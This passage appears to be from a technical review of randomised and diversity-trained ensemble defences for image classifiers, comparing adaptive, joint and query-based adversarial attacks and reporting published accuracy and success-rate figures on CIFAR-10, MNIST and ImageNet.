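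Zhou and colleagues also combined ten noisy copies of the network by vote, and report 50.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at κ = 5. This is hard to reconcile with the 8.9% for a single noisy copy, since a vote among copies that are usually wrong should be less accurate than one of them. Against untargeted attacks at κ = 0, increasing the number of copies from ten to fifty lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 33.5%, although extra copies with the same kind of noise should change a vote very little. One possible explanation is that the copies in the vote had more noise than the single network, which would also have lowered their clean accuracy.

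Their tests with a fixed limit on the change per pixel are less informative. At a limit of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, their untargeted attack left the undefended network with 37.8% accuracy. A strong attack of about that size should reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero, so the 76.9% they report for the noisy network under the same attack is little evidence of its robustness.

The separately trained networks did much better than the noisy one, but the attacker had access to only one of them. When Zhou and colleagues attacked all ten together, the vote's accuracy fell to almost zero. They then answered each query with a new set of ten drawn from a pool of 100 networks. This helped at κ = 0 but less at higher confidence, and it depends on the attacker not having the rest of the pool.

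### Choosing a member at random

A system that picks a random member for each query can also work without that secrecy. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a version that picks between two networks with fixed probabilities. One uses adversarial training, and the other trains on adversarial examples crafted against the first. They tested the system with EOT and could compute the average exactly because there were only two possible outcomes. Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be about 15 percentage points higher than for a single network with adversarial training.

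Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that averaging was the wrong attack in this case. Suppose an attacker may move a picture by a distance of at most 1. Member A fails if the picture moves 0.9 to the right, and member B fails if it moves 0.9 upwards. Moving the picture 1 to the right fools A, so half of all queries get a wrong answer. But the averaged gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal move of length 1 takes the picture only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards. That fools neither member, so the measured accuracy is 100%.

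More computing power doesn't help, because the diagonal move maximises the average loss. If each member's margin equals the distance left to its boundary, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.60 for the diagonal move and 0.54 for the move to the right. Bringing both members close to a mistake raises the loss, even if neither makes one. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same effect in real networks. When they restarted the averaged attack ten times from random points, which should have made it stronger, accuracy rose slightly, from 61.10% to 62.95%.

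Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time. For each member, it estimates the direction and distance to the nearest decision boundary and adds a step in that direction to the change it is building. It keeps the updated change only if the system's average accuracy does not rise. For two-class linear classifiers, they proved that if all members start out correct and some change within the limit fools at least one of them, ARC will find such a change. They also proved that the averaged attack has no such guarantee.

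| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 per pixel | Single network | Random choice, averaged attack | Random choice, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Under ARC, every randomised pair did worse than the single network. The best policy was to use the adversarially trained member every time, which means not randomising. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later reported a stronger attack, ARC-R, on CIFAR-10 systems that choose each member with equal probability.

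The most informative experiment on transfer used three networks that another group had trained to have different weaknesses. Each correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples crafted on the others, but almost none of those crafted on itself. If attacks could do no better than these examples, a network chosen at random from the three would be right about 58% of the time. The averaged attack lowered accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC lowered it to 14.88%. A single change to an input could therefore fool most of the networks at once, so low transfer between pairs of networks is weak evidence that an ensemble is hard to attack.

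Averaging probably works better against noise on the input, because the gradients for different draws of the noise usually point in broadly similar directions. But a test of a noisy ensemble should still measure how often the final answer is wrong rather than rely on the average loss.

### Attackers who can try again

Randomness also creates a weakness that a fixed classifier doesn't have, because an attacker who fails once can submit the same picture again and may get a different result. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor. If the classifier is right with probability p on each independent attempt, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. An adversarial example that succeeds 10% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about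 65%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The attacker may not need an adversarial example. With direct logit noise of s = 1, a single network misclassified the clean handwritten 7 about 7.9% of the time, so ten submissions of the same unaltered image would produce at least one error 56% of the time.

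This calculation applies to one picture at a time, and an average over many pictures can hide very different risks. For example, one of Yazdani and colleagues' noisy ensembles withstood 96.06% of attacks on one member. If the other 3.94% of examples succeed under every draw of the noise and the rest always fail, retrying doesn't help the attacker. If instead every example succeeds on 3.94% of draws, ten attempts raise the attacker's success rate to 33%. The true rate after ten attempts lies between 3.94% and 33%, and Yazdani and colleagues could have measured it by submitting each example several times.

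Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attack attempts on randomised smoothing. They ran a network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided the results into separate votes. They compared this with a version that uses the same noise samples every time. The random version's accuracy kept falling as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same. The random version's accuracy fell even when each vote used 100 copies, as in the original method, though larger votes vary less between attempts.

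### The case for keeping the noise

An attack that averages over ten draws per step needs ten times as many gradients as one that uses a single draw. Athalye and colleagues don't accept this extra computation as a defence, arguing that a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right for an attacker who has the weights and can compute in private. The case for noise is stronger against attackers who can only query the model, because the defender can count their queries, charge for them or block an account that sends too many.

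Noise can also force the attacker to make larger changes to the image. In Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi's CIFAR-10 test, raising κ from 0 to 5 overcame most of the protection from noisy weights but increased the average change by 54%. On MNIST the increase was 20%. This helps the defender where a person might notice the larger change, but the benefit is much smaller than the accuracy figures at κ = 0 suggest.

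The strongest argument for noise is that it can make the network itself less sensitive. Liu and colleagues found that training with their noise layers, like training with noise on the logits, roughly amounts to adding a penalty to the loss. Their penalty is larger when the loss curves sharply as the noise varies. They had to assume that the loss is convex, which is not generally true of deep networks, to conclude that the penalty also limits how fast the loss can change with the picture. Their experiments still support the general idea, since attacks had to be larger to fool the trained network. Noise on the input can also support formal guarantees through randomised smoothing.

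However, a less sensitive network does not need unpredictable noise when it is in use. Lucas and colleagues tested this by building fixed versions of three randomised defences, each reusing the same noise for every picture, and attacking the random and fixed versions with the same gradient-based method. For randomised smoothing, the two versions had the same adversarial accuracy once each vote used about five noisy copies. The two versions also had almost identical results for a defence that adds noise and then cleans the picture with an energy-based model (a network that also scores how natural an image looks).

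The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise and ideally the attack with it. The random version had 88% adversarial accuracy and the fixed version 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three matched the random version. Two or three patterns provide little unpredictability, and an attacker could easily average over all of them. Much of the 21-point gap therefore probably arose because the attack worked poorly against changing noise.

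Later work on this family of defences does use averaging. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, add more noise to pictures that look further from normal data. To study how attacked pictures differ from clean ones, they crafted CIFAR-10 examples by combining EOT with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps within a fixed limit, here 8/255 per pixel. They also report gains in clean accuracy and in accuracy against an adaptive white-box attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, denoise only the inputs that a statistical test flags as adversarial, and also claim gains against adaptive white-box attacks.

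## Training members to differ, and attacking them together

Noise makes an ensemble's members differ only while it is applied. Other defences train the members to differ by adding a term to the loss that rewards differences between them, as DENL's second phase does. These ensembles are deterministic, so they give a cleaner test of whether low transfer between members makes an ensemble hard to fool.

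### Different wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted members that differ without becoming less accurate. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), therefore ignores the correct class and rewards members for spreading their remaining probability differently over the wrong ones. It minimises

L = Σₖ CEₖ − α·H(p̄) − β·log D

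Here CEₖ is the cross-entropy loss of member k, and H(p̄) is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities, which is higher when those averages are more even. The weights α and β set the strength of their terms. D measures diversity as the squared volume spanned by the members' vectors of wrong-class probabilities, each scaled to length 1. For two members, D equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

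Suppose one member gives the handwritten 7 its usual probabilities of 0.844 for "7", 0.114 for "1" and 0.042 for "9". If a second member gives the same probabilities, D is 0. If the second member swaps the probabilities of "1" and "9", D is about 0.58. If one member puts its remaining 0.156 entirely on "1" and the other puts it entirely on "9", D is 1. Both members are equally sure of "7" in all three cases, but in the last case a change to the image that pushes one member to "1" should be less likely to push the other there.

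The diversity term has no effect without the entropy term. Pang and colleagues proved that if α = 0, the best solution is still to give the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves no probability to spread over the wrong classes. Their main experiments used α = 2, β = 0.5 and three members on ten classes. With those settings, the ideal probability of the correct class is about 0.59 by their formula, and each member spreads the other 0.41 over three wrong classes that the other members don't use.

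On CIFAR-10, ADP raised the members' error rates from about 8.5% to between 9.3% and 9.9%, but lowered the ensemble's from 6.78% to 6.56%. The ensemble also improved slightly on MNIST and CIFAR-100, so ADP did not reduce clean accuracy once the members' predictions were averaged. Training took about 10% longer.

Pang and colleagues report that ADP greatly reduced transfer between members. When they attacked the whole ensemble with projected gradient descent (PGD), allowing changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 23.4% without ADP to 48.4% with it. That would be a remarkable gain from a loss that, like DENL's, is computed only from the outputs on clean pictures.

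### Gradients that point apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi aimed at the attack's direction instead. If two members' loss gradients point the same way, a change that hurts one will probably hurt the other, so their training penalises aligned gradients:

L = (1/N) Σₖ CEₖ + λ·log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

The second sum runs over all pairs of the N members, and gₐ is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the pixels. The penalty, called gradient alignment loss (GAL), smoothly approximates the largest cosine among the pairs. They set λ to 0.5. They also replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that keeps a small fraction of each negative value. Otherwise, many entries of the gradients would be zero, and the penalty would provide little training signal.

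Ideally, every pair of gradients would have a cosine of −1, but this is possible only in an ensemble of two. The squared length of the sum of N gradients, each scaled to length 1, is N + N(N − 1) times their average cosine. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(N − 1), or −0.25 for the five members they used.

They measured transfer by crafting adversarial examples on a separate ensemble of five networks with the same designs and training data. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks on CIFAR-10, at two limits on how much each pixel can change.

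| Members | Clean, ordinary | Clean, GAL | 0.03, ordinary | 0.03, GAL | 0.09, ordinary | 0.09, GAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 85.1% | 82.4% | 8.8% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 88.9% | 84.0% | 8.6% | 50.0% | 3.2% | 11.7% |
| Mixed designs | 89.7% | 88.2% | 10.6% | 42.4% | 3.1% | 7.1% |

GAL clearly helped against small transferred changes, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 4.9 points. Most of the benefit was gone when the changes reached a size of 0.09. Kariyappa and Qureshi limited their claim to attackers who do not have the target's weights, and they did not attack the ensemble itself.

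### Why gradients are not enough

A gradient describes a network only in the immediate neighbourhood of a picture. Two members can have perpendicular gradients there while their decision boundaries run close together a short distance away. In 2021 Yang, Li and colleagues, in *TRS*, turned this observation into bounds on transfer. For an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class, the probability that a change of length ε fools both members is at most

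(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the members' average losses on clean pictures, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either has for the attacker's class. B is the maximum length of their gradients, and S is the highest cosine between them. The constant β limits how fast the gradients change from one point to the next, so a smoother network has a smaller β.

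The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. Whatever direction the attacker picks, at least one gradient is at least half that angle away from it. This makes the bound fairly insensitive to the angle between the gradients. If ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.05, ℓ = 3, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.2, the bound is 12.5% for identical gradients and 9.1% for perpendicular ones. Halving the length of the perpendicular gradients lowers it to 5.1%.

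Yang and colleagues therefore penalise two quantities for each pair of members. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between the members' gradients, which is smallest when the gradients are perpendicular. They avoided opposite gradients because these would make the members contradict each other. The second is the combined length of the two gradients, measured at the point near the image where it is largest. Finding that point takes a small search at every training step, as in adversarial training.

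Smoothness can also make an ensemble more vulnerable. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) finds, in the thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, that adversarial examples transfer more between smoother networks. This fits the TRS theory, in which smoothness strengthens the link between similar gradients and transfer, so smooth members with similar gradients should share more adversarial examples.

The thesis's remedy, LOTOS, trains corresponding linear layers in different members to stretch different input directions most. For example, a layer in one member might double horizontal changes and halve vertical ones, while the matching layer in another does the reverse. A horizontal change of length 1 then has length 2 after the first member's layer and 0.5 after the second's. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny concludes that LOTOS offsets the extra transfer. But in this example, a diagonal change of length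 1 has length 1.46 after either layer, and an attacker who knows both members can choose the diagonal.

### One change for every member

An attacker with all the weights has no need for transfer. They can search for a single change δ that solves

maximise (1/K) Σₖ ℓₖ(x + δ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

where ℓₖ is the loss of member k and K is the number of members. The attacker averages gradients at each step, as in EOT, but over the members instead of random draws, and trims any change that exceeds the limit.

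Attacking the members together can fool all of them even when adversarial examples made against each one separately don't fool the others. Suppose, for example, that an attacker can brighten or darken two groups of pixels in the handwritten 7, by amounts a and b between −1 and 1. Member A has a margin of 1.5 − 3a + b, and member B has a margin of 1.5 + a − 3b.

| Attack | a | b | Margin of A | Margin of B |
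|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Strongest on A | 1 | −1 | −2.5 | 5.5 |
| Strongest on B | −1 | 1 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| Both, superimposed | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Joint | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The attack on A makes B more certain of the right answer, and the attack on B does the same for A. Measured transfer is zero in both directions, and the cosine between the members' gradients is −0.6, well below the lowest average possible among five members. Adding the two attacks together cancels them out. Yet the joint attack fools both members without changing any pixel by more than the separate attacks do. It reduces each member's margin by less than an attack on that member alone could, but by enough to push both margins below zero.

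If two members' margins responded in exactly opposite ways to every change in the input, no single change could fool both. For example, if the margins were 1.5 − 3a + 3b and 1.5 + 3a − 3b, they would always add up to 3, so they could not both be negative. With more than two members, the pairs cannot all be exactly opposed.

Perpendicular gradients make a joint attack only moderately harder. If K members have equal margins and perpendicular gradients of equal length, a change that fools all of them must be √K times as long as one that fools a single member. To win a vote of ten networks by fooling six, the attacker needs a change about 2.4 times as long. If the limit is instead on how much each pixel can change, and the members depend on different pixels, the joint attack needs no larger a change per pixel than an attack on one member.

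### Longer attacks on diverse ensembles

Athalye and colleagues set the standard for testing such defences. They ask for an adaptive attack, designed only after the defence is complete, and suggest running many attacks on each image and counting only the most successful.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, applied this standard to thirteen published defences, including ADP, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Pang and colleagues had already attacked ADP's members jointly, but with only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that those attacks had stopped too early, partly because an attack starting from the clean picture did better than a nearly identical one starting from a random point nearby. They attacked the released ADP ensemble on CIFAR-10, again changing each pixel by up to 0.01, and strengthened the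 attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| Adding a boundary attack | 5% |
| Repeating the boundary attack | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the clean one. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, objected that the starting picture had changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, far more than ADP's adversarial training had covered. This objection seems mistaken, because the starting picture may exceed the limit as long as the final change does not, and the 48% figure is for ADP without adversarial training. In any case, ordinary PGD had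 already reduced accuracy to 7%.

Two other ensembles also failed. One trained each member on a different yes-or-no task, which was to tell which of two groups an image's class belonged to, with the ten classes split differently for each member. It then looked up the combined answers in a table of codes. Its reported accuracy was 57% under changes of up to 0.031. Its implementation applied a logarithm twice, which made the gradients numerically unreliable, much as distillation had done. Tramèr and colleagues computed the Carlini–Wagner loss from the raw scores instead and made five attempts at each wrong class, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

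The other ensemble took a majority vote of three networks that store numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the same limit. They had expected to need a better attack, because the ensemble used a vote rather than an average, so fooling two of the networks would have been enough.

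Yang and colleagues measured both transfer and these failures on ensembles of three members, so their experiments connect the two. The table's first column gives the average share of one member's adversarial examples that fooled another, across all six pairings on CIFAR-10. The other columns give accuracy under an automatically tuned version of PGD aimed at the whole ensemble. The DVERGE method uses a form of adversarial training to make members rely on different fragile features.

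| Ensemble | Transfer, changes up to 0.04 | Accuracy, up to 0.01 | Accuracy, up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | – | – |
| GAL | 78% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 61% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| TRS | 23% | 48.6% | 15.0% |
| DVERGE | 14% | 37.5% | 10.2% |

DVERGE had the lowest transfer, but TRS was more accurate under attack. The same was true on MNIST, where average transfer was 17% for DVERGE and 30% for TRS, but with changes of up to 0.1, DVERGE was 63.2% accurate and TRS 91.7%. Low transfer did not make the DVERGE ensemble robust. On CIFAR-10, an example crafted on one member with changes of up to 0.04 fooled another member only about one time in seven, but an attack on all three members with changes half as large cut the ensemble's accuracy to about 10%.

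Yang and colleagues also trained a version of TRS with only the cosine penalty. Ordinary PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.01 reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 50.5% for the full method. Most of TRS's robustness therefore seems to depend on the smoothness penalty, which makes each member harder to attack individually.

### Stronger members or less transfer

Bui and colleagues tested this distinction. In their method, each member trains on clean pictures and on adversarial examples crafted against itself and against the other members. If a member tends to classify an example crafted against another member correctly, training reinforces the right answer. If it tends to get the example wrong, training pushes its probabilities towards an even split, so that it does not outweigh a member that is right.

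They compared this with ADP plus adversarial training, using two members on CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Accuracy under attack | ADP with adversarial training | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each member, own examples | 31.0% and 33.1% | 41.7% and 41.4% |
| Average on the other's examples | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Both members right, joint attack | 25.7% | 39.9% |
| Both members wrong, joint attack | 49.5% | 49.5% |
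| Ensemble right, joint attack | 42.9% | 45.5% |

Bui and colleagues measured transfer between two members by taking adversarial examples made against one and subtracting that member's accuracy on them from the other's. A smaller gap means more transfer. Summed over both directions, the gap was 59.3 points for ADP and only 33.7 for their own method, so they concluded that their more robust ensemble had far more transfer. But the gap also shrinks when members resist attacks on themselves, so it exaggerates the difference in transfer. The second row of the table, calculated from their figures, shows a difference of only 3.3 points between the two ensembles. Their conclusion still holds in a milder form, because ADP's members resisted each other's examples slightly better but the ensemble was easier to fool.

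They also suggest that no ensemble can withstand white-box attacks unless its members withstand direct ones. This describes the networks tested so far well. In principle, though, the two exactly opposed members are a counterexample, since each is easy to fool but their average is not.

### Adding diversity to adversarial training

Defenders of diversity can reply that it was meant to be combined with other defences. Pang and colleagues combined ADP with adversarial training and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 32.8% to 36.2%, with perturbations of up to 0.02. Kariyappa and Qureshi added GAL to training on adversarial examples from a fixed outside network. With perturbations of up to 0.03, accuracy against the most damaging transferred attack rose from 59.9% to 66.9% for the small convolutional members and from 65.9% to 71.3% for ResNet-20, while clean accuracy fell by about three points.

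These tests used either ten-step attacks or transferred examples. Bui and colleagues ran a harder test with Auto-Attack, a standard combination of four attacks, on 1,000 test pictures. Each ensemble had three members, and every network in the table had adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet: clean | Attacked | CIFAR-10, small: clean | Attacked | CIFAR-100, small: clean | Attacked |
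|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.9% | 16.1% | 75.7% | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.3% |
| Ensemble | 86.1% | 18.4% | 76.7% | 25.5% | 40.8% | 15.8% |
| With ADP | 86.2% | 17.6% | 76.6% | 28.1% | 52.6% | 23.0% |
| Bui and colleagues | 84.9% | 20.8% | 75.7% | 31.9% | 54.4% | 25.9% |

With 1,000 pictures, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, so the ResNet results show no clear benefit from ADP and at most a small one from Bui and colleagues' method. The 6.4-point gain for their small CIFAR-10 networks is more convincing. On CIFAR-100, much, but not all, of the improvement comes from better clean accuracy. The share of correctly classified clean pictures that remain correct under attack also rises, from 39% for the plain ensemble to 44% with ADP and 48% with their method.

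## Random outputs against attackers who can only query

Random outputs have their clearest measured effect against attackers who can only submit images and must estimate the gradient from the noisy scores they get back. Adding noise to the logits does not hinder an attacker who computes gradients from the weights.

### How a little noise becomes a large error

Some query attacks read the class scores, while others see only the predicted label. Many score-based attacks compare two nearby pictures to estimate a slope:

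slope ≈ (m(x + hu) − m(x)) / h

Here m is the margin, u is a random direction of length 1 and h is the step size. Suppose each answer adds fresh noise to the margin with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of √2, and dividing by a step of 0.01 raises this to about 141. If the true margin of the handwritten 7 falls by 3 per unit of distance, the estimate has the right sign only about 51% of the time.

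| Step size | Typical error in the slope | Pairs of queries needed to cut the error to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 141 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 200 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

An ordinary user needs only the sign of the margin. The clean 7 has a margin of 2, so the same noise gives that user a wrong answer only 2.3% of the time.

Aithal and Li (2021) measured how small the attacker's signal is. On a CIFAR-10 network, a step of 0.001 changed the probability of the attacker's target class by about 0.0002 on average. Noise of 0.01 is fifty times larger, yet it barely affects accuracy. They estimated that this noise would multiply the number of queries an attacker needs by about 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and by 90 billion on ImageNet, where they assumed a much smaller step. They also tested NES, an attack that estimates gradients, on ImageNet with chosen wrong labels as targets and a limit of a million queries.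 It succeeded every time without noise and 2% of the time with noise of 0.01.

The noise has to be independent from one query to the next. When Aithal and Li instead added a fixed proportion of each score, plus a very small amount of random noise, an attack on CIFAR-10 that had succeeded 99.9% of the time still succeeded at least 84.9% of the time.

An attacker can also take larger steps, although these measure the slope less accurately where the network's output curves. Some attacks don't use slopes. The Square attack, for example, changes a random square patch of the picture and keeps the change if the margin falls. If the noise on each margin has a standard deviation of 1, a patch that lowers the margin by 0.5 will seem to raise it about 36% of the time, but one that lowers it by 3 will seem to raise it only 2% of the time. Random search should therefore be less affected by noise than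 an attack that relies on tiny steps.

### Noise only when the network is unsure

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed adding noise only to low-confidence answers. If the highest class probability is below a threshold θ, the defence adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every class probability. Otherwise it returns the probabilities unchanged. (They call these probabilities "softmax logits", and later papers describe the method as logit noise.)

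The idea is that ordinary images seldom get low-confidence predictions, while an attacker usually has to pass through a region where the top classes have similar scores. Label-only attacks depend on that region even more, because the label changes only at the decision boundary.

With θ = 0.7 and σ = 0.1, the system adds no noise to the clean 7 because its top probability, 0.844, is above θ. The altered 7 has logits of 2.9, 3.1 and 1.0. Its top probability is 0.515, for "1", which is below θ, so the system adds noise and answers "7" about 25% of the time.

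A threshold of at least 0.5 covers every point on the decision boundary, because two tied classes cannot both have a probability above 0.5. Aithal and Li mainly used a threshold of θ = 0.3 for ImageNet, which does not cover a tie at 0.45 each. They justified it with a model in which a correct class with a probability below about 0.32 is almost always less probable than another class. But that model assumes that one other class has about half of the remaining probability, which will not be true for many pictures.

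Accuracy falls more at higher thresholds. With σ = 0.1, ImageNet networks lost between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points at θ = 0.3 and nearly 5 points above θ = 0.6. Networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 lost almost nothing, apart from a small CIFAR-10 network that lost 1.5 points at high thresholds.

On 100 ImageNet images, θ = 0.3 reduced the success rates of four targeted score-based attacks to between 0% and 8%, and of four targeted label-only attacks to zero. Untargeted attacks succeeded more often. SimBA still succeeded 96% of the time at θ = 0.3 but never at θ = 0.4, while Square succeeded 38% of the time at 0.3, 30% at 0.4 and 15% at 0.6. Missed ties may partly explain this, since an untargeted attacker can move towards the nearest decision boundary, which often separates two likely classes.

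Aithal and Li also tested attackers who changed their step size or had a higher query limit, but not attackers who averaged repeated answers. The threshold θ also gives attackers information. They get exact scores until the confidence falls below θ, and can find out where the noise begins by submitting the same picture twice.

### Multiplying the logits by a random factor

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, avoid the loss of accuracy altogether. For each query, their defence draws one positive number r from a uniform distribution and multiplies all the logits by it before the softmax. If pᵢ and pⱼ are the original probabilities of two classes, the new ones satisfy

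pᵢ′ / pⱼ′ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)ʳ

The method is equivalent to running the softmax at a random temperature of 1/r. For any positive r, a ratio of two class probabilities that is above 1 stays above 1, so the classes keep their order and the label never changes.

The table shows the gap between the probabilities of "7" and "1" for the clean 7 and for a version that an attacker has brought close to the boundary. The altered version has logits of 3.1 for "7", 2.9 for "1" and 1.0 for "9".

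| Factor | Clean 7, margin 2 | Altered 7, margin 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If the clean 7 draws a factor of 0.5 and the altered one draws a factor of 10, the gap appears to grow from 0.397 to 0.762, and the attacker discards a change that had almost worked. A search that keeps its best score is especially vulnerable, because after a small factor produces one low score, it will reject real improvements until another small factor comes up.

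Dashtbani and colleagues mainly used factors between 0.5 and 10 or between 0.5 and 1,000. In the wider range, about 99% of draws are above 10, so the system usually returns a probability close to 1 for the top class and close to 0 for the others. The attacker then learns little more than the label. Defensive distillation hid the gradient similarly, by making the logits about a hundred times larger.

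### The 2026 comparison

Dashtbani and colleagues compared the two ranges with three other random defences on a ResNet-18, using 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. Each untargeted attack could change every pixel by up to 0.05 and make up to 10,000 queries. The table gives the attacks' success rates. Bandit estimates the gradient and reuses earlier estimates, while SignHunter searches only for its sign.

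| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Square | NES | SignHunter | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 3.44 points | 79.0% | 88.4% | 60.3% | 54.9% |
| Noise on hidden features | 0.64 points | 70.9% | 84.9% | 45.1% | 57.5% |
| Logit noise | 0.44 points | 66.2% | 87.4% | 43.1% | 51.1% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 79.4% | 18.8% | 25.7% |
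| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 73.0% | 17.9% | 1.6% |

Wide-range scaling did best against all four attacks without reducing clean accuracy. The successful Square attacks on it needed 92 queries on average, compared with 115 on the undefended network. This suggests that the attack either succeeded early, on easy pictures, or stopped making progress.

NES was weakened least, although the slope calculation implies it should have been weakened most. One possible reason is that it used 30 samples for each gradient estimate, which averages out some of the randomness. A fifth attack, ZO-signSGD, also used 30 samples and held up better than Square, SignHunter and Bandit.

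On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and 1,000 validation images, logit noise lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and the Square attack still succeeded 87.8% of the time. With wide-range scaling, the attack succeeded 48.5% of the time and accuracy did not fall. Aithal and Li reported a success rate of only 30% for the Square attack, with a similar accuracy loss of 2.0 points, but they used fewer images and measured the size of the perturbation differently. Dashtbani and colleagues also list only one setting for logit noise, c = 1, whereas Boundary Defense has both a threshold and a noise level. Their version may differ from the original, so the comparison may be unfair to Boundary Defense.

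The scaling figures are less stable than they appear in the table. In a separate test on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the Square attack succeeded 53.0% of the time against wide-range scaling and 69.3% against the narrower range, both about ten points higher than in the table. A random sample of 1,000 pictures would rarely be that far off by chance, so something else about the two tests probably differed.

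The size of the perturbation matters even more. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the limit to 0.1 per pixel, the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 85.5% against wide-range scaling and 96.4% against logit noise. The larger limit helped SignHunter and Bandit much less, and their success rates against wide-range scaling were 36.9% and 0.5%.

### The cost in confidence scores

Scaling preserves accuracy but makes the probabilities a less reliable guide to how often the network is right. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. If predictions made with 95% confidence are right 90% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.05.

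On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the calibration error was 0.027 without a defence, 0.026 with logit noise, 0.040 on average with scaling over the narrower range, and 0.045 with the wider one. This last figure almost equals the network's 4.47% misclassification rate, as one would expect of a system that reports nearly 100% confidence every time.

The average change in the scores looks small by comparison, with a mean distance between the original and defended probability vectors of 0.027 for wide-range scaling and 0.024 for logit noise. However, a good CIFAR-10 network is already close to certain about most pictures, and scaling can hardly change those scores. It mainly distorts the scores for uncertain pictures, where users most need accurate probabilities. Dashtbani and colleagues accept this drawback and mention medical applications, where doctors may act only on confident predictions, and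 systems that use low confidence to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who suspects random scaling can submit each picture several times and average the scores, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. The table gives the Square attack's success rates on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with this averaging. The first two rows come from 2,000 test pictures with a limit of 1,000 attack steps, and the others come from an appendix that uses 1,000 pictures.

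| Queries per picture at each step | Logit noise | Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 69.9% | 55.5% | 42.5% |
| 25 | 87.2% | 62.5% | 75.7% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 72.2% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 84.4% | 74.1% | 73.2% |

Wide-range scaling still seems to defend well when the attacker makes ten queries per picture. With 25, the attack succeeded about three quarters of the time, and successful attacks averaged only 889 queries. The success rate may have stopped rising beyond 25 because more queries per picture leave fewer attack steps within a fixed budget.

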